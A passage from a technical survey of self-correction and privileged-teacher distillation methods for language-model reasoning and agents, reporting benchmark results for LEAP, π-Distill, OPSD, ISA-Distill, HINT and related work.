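The models weren't told whether their answers were right in these tests, so the gains don't depend on having that information when the models are used. He and colleagues compared the methods at the same number of generated responses, and acknowledge that GRPO might benefit from more training. In a separate test of revision, the model was told whether its first answer was right. Revising then added 1.1 points before training, 5.0 after the first phase and 5.3 after the second. Those three figures measure how well the model uses that feedback, not whether it can find its own mistakes.

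Most of the improvement came from the first phase, while the second mainly cut the length of responses in half. The second phase also reduced phrases in which the model reconsiders its answer, without lowering accuracy, unlike the self-distillation of thinking models described earlier. But SD-Zero used only instruction-tuned models. When He and colleagues tried a related self-distillation method on Qwen3-4B with thinking on, the model's contest scores fell.

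Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, instead train a verifier that reads an attempt and writes a verdict and feedback. The verifier learns to match a copy of itself that also sees the reference solution. Qiu and Agarwal found that teachers that see the solution can be poor at flagging errors, but this method also rewards the verifier for correct verdicts. Once trained, the verifier works without the solution, and the model revises its answer until the verifier accepts it or the rounds run out.

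The test used science questions that Qwen3-8B had failed in every trial attempt. The model scored 1.5% without revision, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. On questions it had solved less than a fifth of the time, the figures were 11.5%, 11.4% and 42.4%. Choosing hard questions favours revision, because there are few right answers to spoil. The untrained verifier had the same advantage but barely changed the scores, so the training clearly helped. The gain on an ordinary mix of questions could still be much smaller.

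They also openly used an oracle as a diagnostic, replacing every verdict with the true one and varying only the written feedback. On the easier of two sets of hard mathematics problems, untrained feedback added 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong, and trained feedback added another 3.2. So being told that an answer is wrong is only part of what helps a model fix it.

Practice with feedback can also improve first attempts. On the same set of problems, a model trained to revise with the verifier's help improved from 36.7% to 47.7% on its first attempt, where it gets no feedback. Further ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly reports that models trained only to judge their own solutions ended up about as accurate as models trained to produce solutions.

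### Where current models stand

Revising every answer can still lower accuracy. Zhang tested 29 open models, including some thinking models, without outside feedback. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on the yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on GSM8K. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers there but changed 31 right ones to wrong, though about half of its first attempts hit a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens.

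*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction within roughly 21–55% of thinking models' responses, compared with 3–15% for other models. But *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reflections after a thinking model's first candidate answer confirm that answer, and usually fewer than 2% change a wrong answer to a right one. These figures for reflections exclude mistakes the model catches before it proposes an answer.

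A wrong draft can also make the next attempt worse. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a wrong draft in the prompt and told thinking models to check it before solving the problem. On ten problems from the 2024 AIME, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% with no draft to 17.5% with one. GPT-5 fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%. Most open models still did substantially worse on most tests even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. When an oracle marks a draft wrong, it is therefore more useful to have such models start again than revise it.

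In some settings, a small learned judge can replace the oracle. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, trained one to flag attempts that were probably wrong. Another small network chose a paragraph break at which to cut each flagged attempt. The researchers then added a new user message, "Resolve this concisely.", and the thinking model continued from there. Across four models and six mathematics tests, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.3% with the learned judge, and to 55.9% when an oracle flagged the attempts.

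However, the judge's task was easy, because the token limit was tight and the judge automatically flagged any attempt without a readable final answer. Part of the gain probably comes from telling models to finish when they were running out of tokens. Doubling the limit cut the method's lead over the best alternative from 16.2 points to 4.9.

### When the oracle is available in use

Sometimes a program can check answers in use as well as in training, so it is legitimate to stop revising once an answer passes. For example, a programmer may have unit tests that specify what the code should do. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found significant gains when a model revised its code against such tests, but the method struggled on basic problems when the model wrote the tests itself. A model that misunderstands a task can write a wrong program and a wrong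 test that the program passes.

Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter, accepting a formal proof only if every step is valid. Acceptance shows that the proof is valid, but not that the formal statement captures the original question. *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes a loop in which a failed proof and Lean's error message go into the prompt for the next attempt. But error messages can keep a model working on a hopeless plan. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) gives an example from a 1966 Putnam competition problem, where repeated corrections kept the same flawed chain of lemmas, while independent restarts with the same computing budget found a valid proof.

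Even a simple check helps only if the model acts on the result. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models used a tool to test whether the web links they cited worked. In final answers, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 7.5% of GPT-5-nano's. GPT-5-nano's rate was higher because it called the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

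## How do teachers that see hidden state correct text and web agents?

A teacher that sees the hidden state of a game, a shop or a code repository can turn an agent's failed attempts into useful training data. Agents trained this way have made large gains on new tasks done without help. But the corrections have to make sense given what the agent has seen. When the teacher openly uses the hidden state in its corrections, training on them can make the agent far worse than before.

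### The LEAP loop

Choudhury and Sodhi call the method behind the phone game LEAP, short for "learning from experts with access to privilege". It is a version of DAgger with a language model as the expert:

1. Fine-tune the student on demonstrations that give a reason before each action. For the game and the shop, the actions came from existing demonstrations and GPT-4o wrote the reasons.
2. Have the student attempt the training tasks, and collect the attempts that fail.
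3. Show the teacher each failed attempt along with the hidden state. The teacher rewrites the student's reasons and actions.
4. Add the corrections to all the earlier data, fine-tune the student again, and return to step 2. At the end, keep the student that does best on validation tasks.

In ALFWorld, the teacher sees which objects the task needs, where they are, and an optimal sequence of actions. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it sees the required attributes and options, the price limit, and the name of a product that meets them all. In InterCode Bash, where the agent handles files by typing commands, the teacher sees a correct command.

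The teacher's instructions for ALFWorld tell it to choose only actions available at that step and to assume that the student really made its earlier moves. The reasons the teacher gives may use only what the student had seen by then, and should state a general principle instead of the hidden fact.

In the phone game, the move to desk 1 depends on the hidden state, but the stated reason, that phones are often in desks, doesn't. One such correction could mislead the student, since the next phone may be in a drawer. Over many games, though, the student learns from the corrections where ALFWorld tends to put things. The student is again learning from the average teacher, which is useful here. When looking for a watch, the student at first searched the shelves one by one and ran out of time. After a round of corrections, it tried the side table and then the dresser, and finished quickly. GPT-4o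 also searches likely places, but its expectations come from internet text and don't always match the game.

### What the bound says

A correction is realizable if the student could have arrived at it from what it can see. Choudhury and Sodhi prove a bound that shows why this matters. Let *J* be a policy's expected total reward and *L* the number of steps in a task. After *N* rounds, at least one of the students satisfies

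$$\frac{J(\pi_S)}{L} \;\ge\; \frac{J(\pi_T)}{L} - H\,(\varepsilon + \gamma_N).$$

- *J*(π<sub>T</sub>)/*L* is the teacher's quality, meaning the reward per step it would earn by acting itself with the hidden state.
- ε is the realizability gap, the average distance between the teacher's action probabilities and those of the best student that sees only *h*. The distance adds up the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 to 2. The average is over whichever policy's histories make it largest.
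- *H* is the recoverability coefficient, the most reward that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over afterwards.
- γ<sub>N</sub> is the regret, which measures how much worse the successive students match the corrections than the best single student would have. It shrinks as the rounds continue.

Suppose a task has 30 steps, the teacher would earn a total reward of 1, ε is 0.15 and γ<sub>N</sub> is 0.05. If a wrong action lowers the total reward by at most 0.1 (*H* = 0.1), the student loses at most 30 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.6 and earns at least 0.4. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, *H* is 1 and the lower bound falls to −5, which guarantees nothing.

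Using more of the hidden state makes the teacher better and its mistakes easier to repair, but it widens the realizability gap. The ideal teacher in the theory therefore stays as close as possible to the informed teacher while keeping its KL divergence from an uninformed expert to at most δ, which limits ε to √(2δ). Its probabilities are a weighted geometric mean of the informed teacher's and the uninformed expert's.

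For example, suppose the weights are equal, the only choice is between one place and everywhere else, and the informed teacher gives 99% to the phone's true location. If the phone is on a desk, and an uninformed expert would give that location 30%, the compromise teacher gives it 87%. If the phone is in the fridge, where an uninformed expert would look one time in a thousand, the compromise teacher gives the fridge only 24%. The compromise teacher thus gives the true location much less probability than the informed teacher does when an uninformed expert would almost never look there.

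Choudhury and Sodhi couldn't compute this compromise because GPT-4o doesn't provide the necessary probabilities. They approximated it by instructing the teacher to keep the hidden state secret. The approximation is loose because the instruction changes the teacher's reasons more than its actions, so the teacher can still send the student straight to the right desk.

### How much the students improved

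| Test | Student | After demonstrations | After corrections | GPT-4o, no hidden state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (134 unfamiliar games) | Llama 3, 8 billion | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop (average score out of 100) | Llama 3, 8 billion | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| InterCode Bash | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |
| InterCode Bash | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 41.4% | 49.9% | 71.3% |

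The title *Better than Your Teacher* refers to the last column, where GPT-4o acts without the hidden state. The GPT-4o that corrected the students had an optimal sequence of actions in its prompt. With that help it would presumably solve most of the games, so the students have not beaten it.

In ALFWorld, almost all of the gain came in the first round, which raised the student's score to 91.0%. The score fell to 83.6% after the second round and rose to 91.8% after the third. The drop was ten games, so small differences between rounds mean little.

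Part of the WebShop gain may have little to do with hidden information. The uncorrected student often kept browsing after it had found a good product. The teacher is told to correct indecision, since buying an imperfect product is better than running out of time. This rule is the same for every customer, so a student can learn it fully.

The teacher doesn't have to be a stronger model. When the 8-billion-parameter student corrected its own ALFWorld attempts with access to the hidden state, its success rate rose from 65.7% to 82.1% after one round and 91.8% after two, the same final score as with GPT-4o as the teacher. The hidden state therefore accounts for most of the improvement in this game. Choudhury and Sodhi don't expect this to hold for every task, since some need a strong model to make use of the hidden state. The student also has to be reasonably competent to start with, and this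 one solved only 0.7% of the games before the demonstrations.

They also compared ways of learning from the corrections. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a student to prefer the corrected step to its original one. After one round, DPO reached at most 71.6% on the unfamiliar games, compared with 91.0% for fine-tuning. A related method, KTO, reached 88.1% when trained only on the corrected steps. Both preference methods used a learning rate 60 times lower than fine-tuning, but KTO's result suggests that the lower rate isn't the main reason for DPO's small gain. They propose that DPO gained less because it treats the correction only as better than the student's original step, while fine-tuning treats it as better than every alternative.

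### Five degrees of disclosure

Choudhury and Sodhi tested the trade-off in the bound by writing five versions of the teacher's ALFWorld instructions and training a student for one round with each. The first teacher made essentially no use of the hidden state. The second had to use it "sparingly", the fourth could include it freely, and the fifth went further still.

The student's success rate was 73.1% with the first teacher, peaked at 91% with the third, and fell to 5.2% with the fifth. The first result is the closest thing in the paper to a control, because the corrections come from the same model without help from the hidden state. About 18 percentage points of the student's peak success rate therefore seem to depend on the teacher using the hidden state.

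The collapse is more surprising, since the student had scored 65.7% before any corrections. In one example involving a kettle, the third and fifth teachers both choose the right action, but the third explains that kettles are likely to be on stove burners, while the fifth cites the kettle's hidden location. So the harm probably comes mostly from the reasons the teacher gives. A student that learns to begin by stating where the kettle is will also state a location in a new game, without having seen the kettle, and may then treat its own invention as fact. Ortega and colleagues described this delusion, though the experiment didn't check whether the students behaved this way.

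### Learning from actions without the reasoning

LEAP needs an environment where a program can read the hidden state. π-Distill, in which Penaloza and colleagues train one model as both teacher and student, needs only hints made from a stronger agent's successful actions.

Write *o* for a whole attempt, including the reasoning, and *R*(*o*) for its reward. The teacher's objective is

$$J_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_T}\big[R(o)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S).$$

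It rewards success with the hint, and the KL term penalizes behaviour that would be unlikely without it. The student learns from the same attempts:

$$J_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_T}\left[\frac{\pi_S(o \mid h)}{\pi_T(o \mid h, c)}\,R(o)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S).$$

The ratio gives less weight to attempts that the student would rarely make alone. In each formula, training treats the other role's probabilities as fixed. The full objective is α*J*<sub>teacher</sub> + (1 − α)*J*<sub>student</sub>. If α is 1, only the teacher trains directly, but the student can still improve because the two share parameters.

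Penaloza and colleagues also tested a form of OPSD in which the student makes the attempts. The student is trained to maximize the usual reward minus a penalty for its reverse KL divergence from the teacher.

The tests were TravelPlanner, in which an agent plans trips under constraints, and τ-Bench, which simulates customer service. Training on τ-Bench used only the retail tasks, so the airline tasks test transfer to another business. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three runs:

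| Training | TravelPlanner | τ-Bench retail | τ-Bench airline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Fine-tuning on actions, then RL | 31.3% | 23.5% | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on actions and reasoning, then RL | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| OPSD with reward | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill, student only (α = 0) | 40.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% |
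| π-Distill, both (α = 0.5) | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |
| π-Distill, teacher only (α = 1) | 44.1% | 29.7% | 9.3% |

On TravelPlanner, every version of π-Distill clearly beat the standard recipe, even when that recipe had the stronger agent's full reasoning. The student came close to the 45.0% scored by the stronger agent, DeepSeek-chat-v3.1. On retail tasks, the advantage over the full-reasoning recipe was at most two points, about as large as the variation between runs, and DeepSeek scored far higher, at 51.3%. The airline test has only 50 tasks, and its scores varied too much to rank the methods. The comparison also favors the new methods somewhat, because the table reports each one's score with the best of the three kinds of hint.

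The researchers then gave the retail-trained models an unfamiliar search tool and questions from seven datasets. With the 8-billion-parameter model, OPSD and the two versions of π-Distill that train the student directly did significantly better than the full-reasoning recipe. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the full-reasoning recipe was best and OPSD hurt performance. Plain reinforcement learning made every model worse at these questions than before training, while π-Distill caused no significant loss.

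### Which hints worked

The three kinds of hint (tool calls with arguments, tool names alone, and a summary by the model being trained) differ in usefulness and in how much they change the model's behaviour. For π-Distill, hints that changed behaviour more tended to produce worse students. On τ-Bench, training only the student worked best with tool names alone, which change behaviour least. On TravelPlanner, it failed when the hint initially made the 8-billion-parameter model worse, because the student then had little good behaviour to copy.

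Training only the teacher solved that problem because the model could learn to use the hint. But it failed when the two roles started out too similar, as they became nearly identical early in training and the teacher learned to ignore its hint. Training both roles was the most reliable choice and came last in only one of 16 comparisons. OPSD usually did best with the most detailed hint, although on τ-Bench that hint gave the 8-billion-parameter model its worst result. Penaloza and colleagues note that these patterns come from existing runs, which didn't vary one factor at a time.

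The teacher mentioned its hint more often as training went on. Penalizing these mentions reduced them slightly and did not affect performance. This seems to conflict with LEAP's disclosure test, but the difference in training may explain why. LEAP fine-tunes on every correction at full weight, while π-Distill gives less weight to attempts that the student would be unlikely to make and also learns from failures. The measure of disclosure was also crude, because it looked for words such as "hint" and "secret" and would miss an agent that used an order number it had never looked up.

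### Checking that a step is supported

Software repair suits privileged teachers because every solved issue comes with the developer's patch. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) uses the patch to build demonstrations, but the agent that writes them never sees the patch. A language model first turns the patch into a graph of the facts and intermediate results that a programmer would need, typically 18 per issue. For each one, the graph lists which others must come first and the action that would reveal or produce it, such as reading a file or running a test.

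An agent that can't see the patch then works on the issue, and the system samples several continuations of ten steps at a time. The system may rewrite one step in a continuation to move towards the next entry in the graph. A program rejects the rewritten step if it names a file or function that hasn't appeared in the agent's observations, and another model rejects it if its reasoning goes beyond the evidence so far. The system keeps the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, and discards the whole demonstration if the final patch fails the tests.

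The students then tried SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

| Training data | 32-billion-parameter student | 14-billion-parameter student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that passed the tests, no use of the patch | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Patch-guided runs, same number | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| Patch-guided runs, all | 50.4% | 43.2% |
| Patch-guided runs, all, without the evidence check | 43.2% | 35.0% |

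Most of the gain came from having more demonstrations. Without the patch, the agent that wrote them failed every time on 70% of the training issues, so the usual method produced no demonstrations for those issues. The evidence check was almost as important. Without it, the smaller student did slightly worse than one trained with no help from the patch. LEAP only asks its teacher to give reasons that the student could have reached, whereas this system checks each rewritten step and rejects those that fail.

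*SWE-Ladder* (2026) applies the same concern to a teacher that scores tokens. It combines GRPO with OPSD and shows the teacher only what relates to one stage of the repair at a time. The teacher first sees which files and lines the patch changes, and scores only the steps in which the student looks for the fault. It then sees the failing tests and scores attempts to reproduce the problem. Finally, it sees the patch and scores the edits.

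With a 4-billion-parameter model, training with the staged teacher raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved from 9.6% to 16.4%. GRPO alone reached 10.4%, and a teacher that always saw the full patch reached 12.4%. The full-patch teacher also made the student check its work less often. Before training, the student successfully reran its own test script after its last edit in 22.6% of attempts. This share fell to 16.2% with the full-patch teacher and rose to 30.0% with the staged teacher.

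The order of the stages seems to matter more than limiting what each teacher sees. Reversing the order gave 11.4%, and training on all three stages at once gave 12.4%, even though each step's teacher still saw only the evidence for its stage. When the researchers trained only on fault-finding steps, a teacher with the patch did nearly as well as one with just the locations (13.6% vs. 14.4%). These are single runs of one small model, so a gap of a few points could be chance.

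A teacher that can see the answer may undervalue searching for it, so *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (2026) tries to match the teacher's feedback to what a search agent knows at each point.

### Agents that use screens

Agents that operate phones and computers work from screenshots, so a teacher can readily be given privileged information in the form of the next screenshot, which shows what an action did. In *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026), the teacher sees the next screenshot from a successful run and rescores the student's proposed action. Training uses the teacher's scores only if the student's action was wrong and the teacher's corrections recover the right one. This filter removes cases where the extra screenshot led the teacher to the wrong action, but it doesn't test whether the student could have chosen the right action from the information it had.

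In *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026), the student's response contains an action followed by a note of what to remember. The teacher uses the next screenshot only to score the note, after the action is fixed, so knowledge of the result can't influence the choice of action.

Other systems judge each step separately. *ComputerSD* (2026) trains a model to analyse screens and uses that model's assessment of each step to decide how much to trust the teacher's token scores. *AHEAD* gives the teacher the environment's replies and adds written hints on steps where the agent made an error, because a reply can show that an action failed without showing what to do instead. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) uses the correct answers and an agent's failed attempts to train a separate adviser, which then guides the agent.

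*PCSD* (2026) avoids hidden state. Its teacher sees descriptions of reusable skills, such as how to handle objects or navigate, but no object locations, future observations or expert runs. The system selects these skills using only the task description, which the student also sees, so the teacher's extra information never depends on anything hidden from the student. The student can therefore, in principle, learn to match the teacher exactly.

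## Do agents with better-informed teachers stop looking for information?

Agents search less when they learn to match a teacher that has already seen the evidence or the answer. In the clearest measurement, agents made about a third fewer searches per question, and the remaining searches found the answer less often. An informed teacher can also do damage in other ways. Agents whose teacher saw a full demonstration got worse at customer service and shopping while taking more turns, which suggests that they were copying the demonstration rather than just finishing early.

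### What would count as evidence

If a teacher has the answer in its prompt, a search that would find the answer is as useless to it as the note in the drawer game. The teacher is therefore likely to give the search little credit, even when the student needs it.

Researchers can test this prediction by checking whether the teacher gives a useful search a lower score when it sees the fact, whether its students then search less, and whether they answer fewer questions correctly. A drop in searches isn't enough to show harm, because an agent that stops looking up things it reliably remembers saves time and money. The students that learned where ALFWorld tends to put things also needed fewer steps. If a student is harmed by skipping searches it needed, it should be less accurate than a similar student that kept searching.

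### Do teachers undervalue useful searches?

*Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* tests the teacher's scores on 698 recorded searches for HotpotQA questions. A 3-billion-parameter agent continued from each search 16 times with the real results and 16 times with the relevant passages masked. A search counted as useful if the agent was right more often with the passages, and 396 searches met this test. The same model then scored the words of each search with and without the relevant fact in its prompt. Adding the fact lowered the score for 251 of the 396 useful searches (63.4%).

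If the extra text moved the scores at random, about half would fall, so this is a clear but not overwhelming tendency. Comparing the fact with irrelevant text of the same length gave a similar figure, 65.2%. But many of the drops were small or depended on how the fact was worded. Only 43.2% of the useful searches lost more than a small threshold under two wordings of the fact and against both comparisons. The score also covers the words of the query, so in some cases the teacher may have given a higher score to a different search, rather than to not searching.

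Extra information has a much larger effect when the informed model does the task itself. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter web agent 50 training questions. With only the question, it took 17.7 turns on average and was right 46% of the time. With short pieces of evidence added to its prompt, it took 3.5 turns and was right 82% of the time. With the answer as well, it took 2.4 turns and was right 96% of the time. A student that copies these short searches is likely to stop searching too soon.

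### Do students search less?

The most direct measurement comes from Liang, Ma and Chen (2026), in *Search-E1*. They alternated GRPO with OPSD, using a 3-billion-parameter model that could search Wikipedia up to four times per question. For each training question, they took the successful attempt with the fewest searches and showed the teacher some or all of it. These are the students' results on seven sets of questions:

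| What the teacher saw | Searches per question | Searches that returned the answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 2.05 | 52.0% | 42.6% |
| The queries | 2.12 | 54.3% | 44.0% |
| The queries and the final answer | 1.91 | 48.7% | 42.5% |
| The queries and the retrieved passages | 1.74 | 50.1% | 42.8% |
| The whole attempt | 1.38 | 46.2% | 42.0% |

Students whose teacher saw the whole attempt made a third fewer searches than students whose teacher saw no extra information. If they had dropped only redundant searches, the share of searches that returned the answer should have risen, but it fell by almost six points. Accuracy fell by just 0.6 points, nearly all of it on multi-hop questions, which require the agent to find one fact before it can look for the next. On single-hop questions, which need only one fact, the difference was 0.1 points. Someone who pays for every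 search might accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for fewer searches, but the student whose teacher saw only the queries was two points more accurate.

The student whose teacher saw the retrieved passages searched 15% less than the student with no privileged teacher and was about as accurate, so it seems to have skipped mostly searches it didn't need.

A list of queries works well as privileged information because it shows the teacher what to look for but not what the searches returned, so the teacher still has a reason to search. Shuffling the queries lowered accuracy to 43.1%, which suggests that the teacher uses them as a plan. The list can still reveal some search results, since a later query may name a person whom an earlier search identified. Adding the final answer made the privileged text only six tokens longer on average but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. This fits Robert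 and Qader's proposed rule that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

In *SD-Search*, from the same company, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in accuracy. Their teacher saw the queries from every attempt at a question and whether each attempt succeeded. When it also saw the retrieved documents and the reasoning, the student's accuracy fell by 3.0 points. They attribute this to the teacher favouring continuations that skip retrieval. But their loss function applies only to the words inside a query, not to the decision to start one, so the student may have learned to write worse queries instead.

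Wu and colleagues measured the effect of copying on the live web. They trained agents for 50 steps and tested them on part of BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online:

| Training | Turns per question | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 12.8% |
| OPSD, matching the teacher directly | 30.9 | 11.8% |
| Teacher adjusts the reward for each token | 35.5 | 11.8% |
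| Teacher adjusts the reward for each step | 37.5 | 14.5% |

The student that matched the teacher took 14% fewer turns than the GRPO student and was one point less accurate. The missing searches may not explain the lost point, because the student in the third row took almost as many turns as the GRPO student and was no more accurate than the one that matched the teacher. The one-point gap could also be chance. So the experiment is good evidence that students learn to take fewer turns from the teacher, but weaker evidence that taking fewer turns alone made them less accurate.

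There is less evidence about other ways of gathering information, though *SWE-Ladder* did find that agents reran tests less when the teacher always saw the full patch.

### Letting the reward set the direction

The last row of that table is Wu and colleagues' own method, step-level self-distilled policy optimization (SSPO). The final result decides whether training makes an attempt more or less likely, and the teacher decides only by how much at each step. A step consists of the agent's reasoning and its search. If *A* is the attempt's weight in GRPO, and *P<sub>T</sub>* and *P<sub>S</sub>* are the probabilities that teacher and student give to the whole step, SSPO multiplies *A* by

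$$w = \min\!\left(\left(\frac{P_T}{P_S}\right)^{\operatorname{sign}(A)},\ 1+\epsilon\right),$$

where ε limits how far the weight can grow. In a failed attempt, *A* is normally negative. If the teacher finds a step twice as likely as the student does, the penalty for that step is halved. If the teacher finds it less likely, the penalty grows, but only up to the limit. Successful attempts keep their ordinary weights, so the teacher can't discourage a search that led to a right answer.

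The teacher's bias remains, because a useful search in a failed attempt can still get a larger penalty than it deserves. Even so, the students kept searching. On three full tests, SSPO averaged 20.5 turns and a score of 46.0%, compared with 20.0 turns and 43.6% for GRPO. The teacher tended to be lenient towards steps that checked one specific point and harsh towards steps that sent several broad queries at once. This is useful because it makes each search more focused without reducing how often the agent searches.

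### Matching feedback to what the student can recall

A student gains nothing from looking up a fact it already knows, so the right amount of credit for a search depends on the student. *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* builds this into a method called information-state-aware distillation (ISA-Distill), which works as follows:

1. For a step in the student's attempt, a selector picks a relevant fact from the reference evidence and turns it into a question, such as where the singer Donna Summer died.
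2. The student answers this question 32 times without searching. Its average uncertainty over the words of its answers gives an estimate, *k*, of how likely it is to recall the fact correctly. The researchers fit the conversion from uncertainty to *k* in advance, using other questions with known answers.
3. The teacher scores the student's original step in two ways. In the fact-using view, its prompt contains the fact and an instruction to use it. In the evidence-seeking view, its prompt contains only the question and an instruction to look for evidence.
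4. Training mixes the two scores, giving weight *k* to the fact-using view and 1 − *k* to the evidence-seeking view.

In symbols, let *q*<sub>0</sub> be the probability of a token without any addition to the prompt, and *q<sub>K</sub>* and *q<sub>S</sub>* its probabilities in the fact-using and evidence-seeking views. The correction is

$$c = k\tanh\!\Big(5\log\frac{q_K}{q_0}\Big) + (1-k)\tanh\!\Big(5\log\frac{q_S}{q_0}\Big),$$

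and the token's weight in GRPO changes from *A* to *A* + 0.2|*A*|*c*. The function tanh keeps each term between −1 and 1, so the correction changes the weight by at most 20% and can't reverse its sign.

Suppose a token in a search query comes from a successful attempt and starts with a weight of 1. The fact-using view makes the token 10% less likely, and the evidence-seeking view makes it 20% more likely. If the student probably can't recall the fact (*k* = 0.1), the weight rises to 1.12. If it probably can (*k* = 0.9), the weight falls to 0.93. The same search therefore gets more credit when the student is less likely to know the fact.

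With a 7-billion-parameter model, ISA-Distill made 7.2% fewer searches on single-hop questions (1.99 per question instead of 2.14) than EviSD, an earlier method whose teacher sees the supporting evidence when it scores a search. On multi-hop questions it made 2.9% more (2.53 instead of 2.46), a modest increase of about one extra search for every 14 questions. Average accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 47.2% for EviSD, with small gains on all seven sets of questions, so the agent saved searches on single-hop questions without losing accuracy.

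In one multi-hop example, both agents began with the same search. The results showed that Donna Summer was the mother of the person in the question and that her funeral was in Nashville, but not where she died. The ISA-Distill agent searched again and found that she died in Naples, Florida. The EviSD agent stopped after the first search and named a hospital in Miami, which nothing in its results supported.

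A comparison with a 3-billion-parameter model shows what each view contributes:

| Feedback during training | Searches per question | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 1.53 | 34.1% |
| Fact-using view only | 1.92 | 41.2% |
| Evidence-seeking view only | 2.97 | 43.3% |
| Fixed mix, 20% fact-using | 2.13 | 41.3% |
| ISA-Distill | 2.22 | 43.9% |

Students trained with only the fact-using view made about one search fewer per question than students trained with only the evidence-seeking view, and were two points less accurate. This matches the prediction, but the views also differ in their instructions, so hiding the fact may not explain the whole difference. Even the fact-using students searched more than the untrained model, because they were also trained with a reward for right answers. An informed teacher can therefore limit how much searching increases during training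 without reducing it below its starting level.

The evidence-seeking students almost always used all three of their allowed searches. ISA-Distill was slightly more accurate with a quarter fewer searches, so some of theirs were unnecessary. The fixed mix's result is harder to explain, because it gave 80% of the weight to the evidence-seeking view but did no better than the fact-using view alone. Choosing the weight separately for each fact may be important, or results may vary by a point or two from run to run.

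### Copying a demonstration

In customer service, an agent gathers information by looking up orders and talking to the customer, so a demonstration contains much more than a list of facts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, showed the teacher a complete successful run of the same task by another model, and had it score every action in the student's own attempt. They also tested a teacher that saw only the environment's reply to the current action, and their own method, HINT. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model:

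| Training | τ-Bench retail | Turns | WebShop | Turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.2% | 10.5 | 21.8% | 8.6 |
| Teacher sees a full demonstration | 22.5% | 12.4 | 17.4% | 10.6 |
| Teacher sees the reply to the action | 30.4% | 11.5 | 37.5% | 10.4 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 13.4 | 65.0% | 8.1 |
| HINT | 34.9% | 9.6 | 68.8% | 8.1 |

The demonstration made the student worse than the untrained model. This is a single training run, and the drop on τ-Bench was about five of the 115 test tasks. But success also fell on the airline tasks and on all three tests with a 30-billion-parameter model. In every case, the agent took more turns than before training.

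Liu and colleagues conclude that the teacher was rewarding actions for matching the demonstration, whether or not they made sense in the student's conversation. Suppose the demonstration cancels an order just after looking it up. A teacher that sees this demonstration may favour cancelling the order even when the student hasn't looked it up yet. The rise in turns counts against the idea that these agents finished too early. But it doesn't show that they gathered enough information, because an agent can skip a lookup and then spend several turns on actions that fail as a result.

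Showing the teacher a full successful attempt also caused problems for search agents. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter student's success rate stayed near zero for much of training, and that it fell back on stock patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question. They suggest that the teacher behaves as if it has already found the evidence, while the student still has to look for it. But much of the collapse happened because the teacher's weights were changing along with the student's. With a slowly changing teacher, average accuracy rose from 11.4% before training to 20.6%, still well below the 34.8% that GRPO reached. The demonstration itself also seems to have been harmful. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model was the teacher,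 students did worse if the teacher saw a successful attempt than if it didn't.

HINT replaces the demonstration with a short diagnosis of each turn. After an attempt, the model reads the whole conversation and its outcome and writes what was wrong with each action, sometimes with a correction. The teacher then rescores each action with that turn's diagnosis, the environment's reply and the final outcome in its prompt. The teacher doesn't see later actions, so it has no sequence to copy.

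An error message shows where a mistake surfaced, which may not be where the agent made the decision that caused it. In one example, the agent made up a customer's name instead of asking for it, then looked up an account with that name. The reply was only that no such user existed. A teacher that saw this reply disagreed with the student mainly about the invented name, while the teacher with the diagnosis disagreed about the choice of tool. Across all turns where the agent chose the wrong tool, the tool's name accounted for 2.2% of the disagreement between student and teacher when the teacher saw just the reply, and for 37.6% with HINT.

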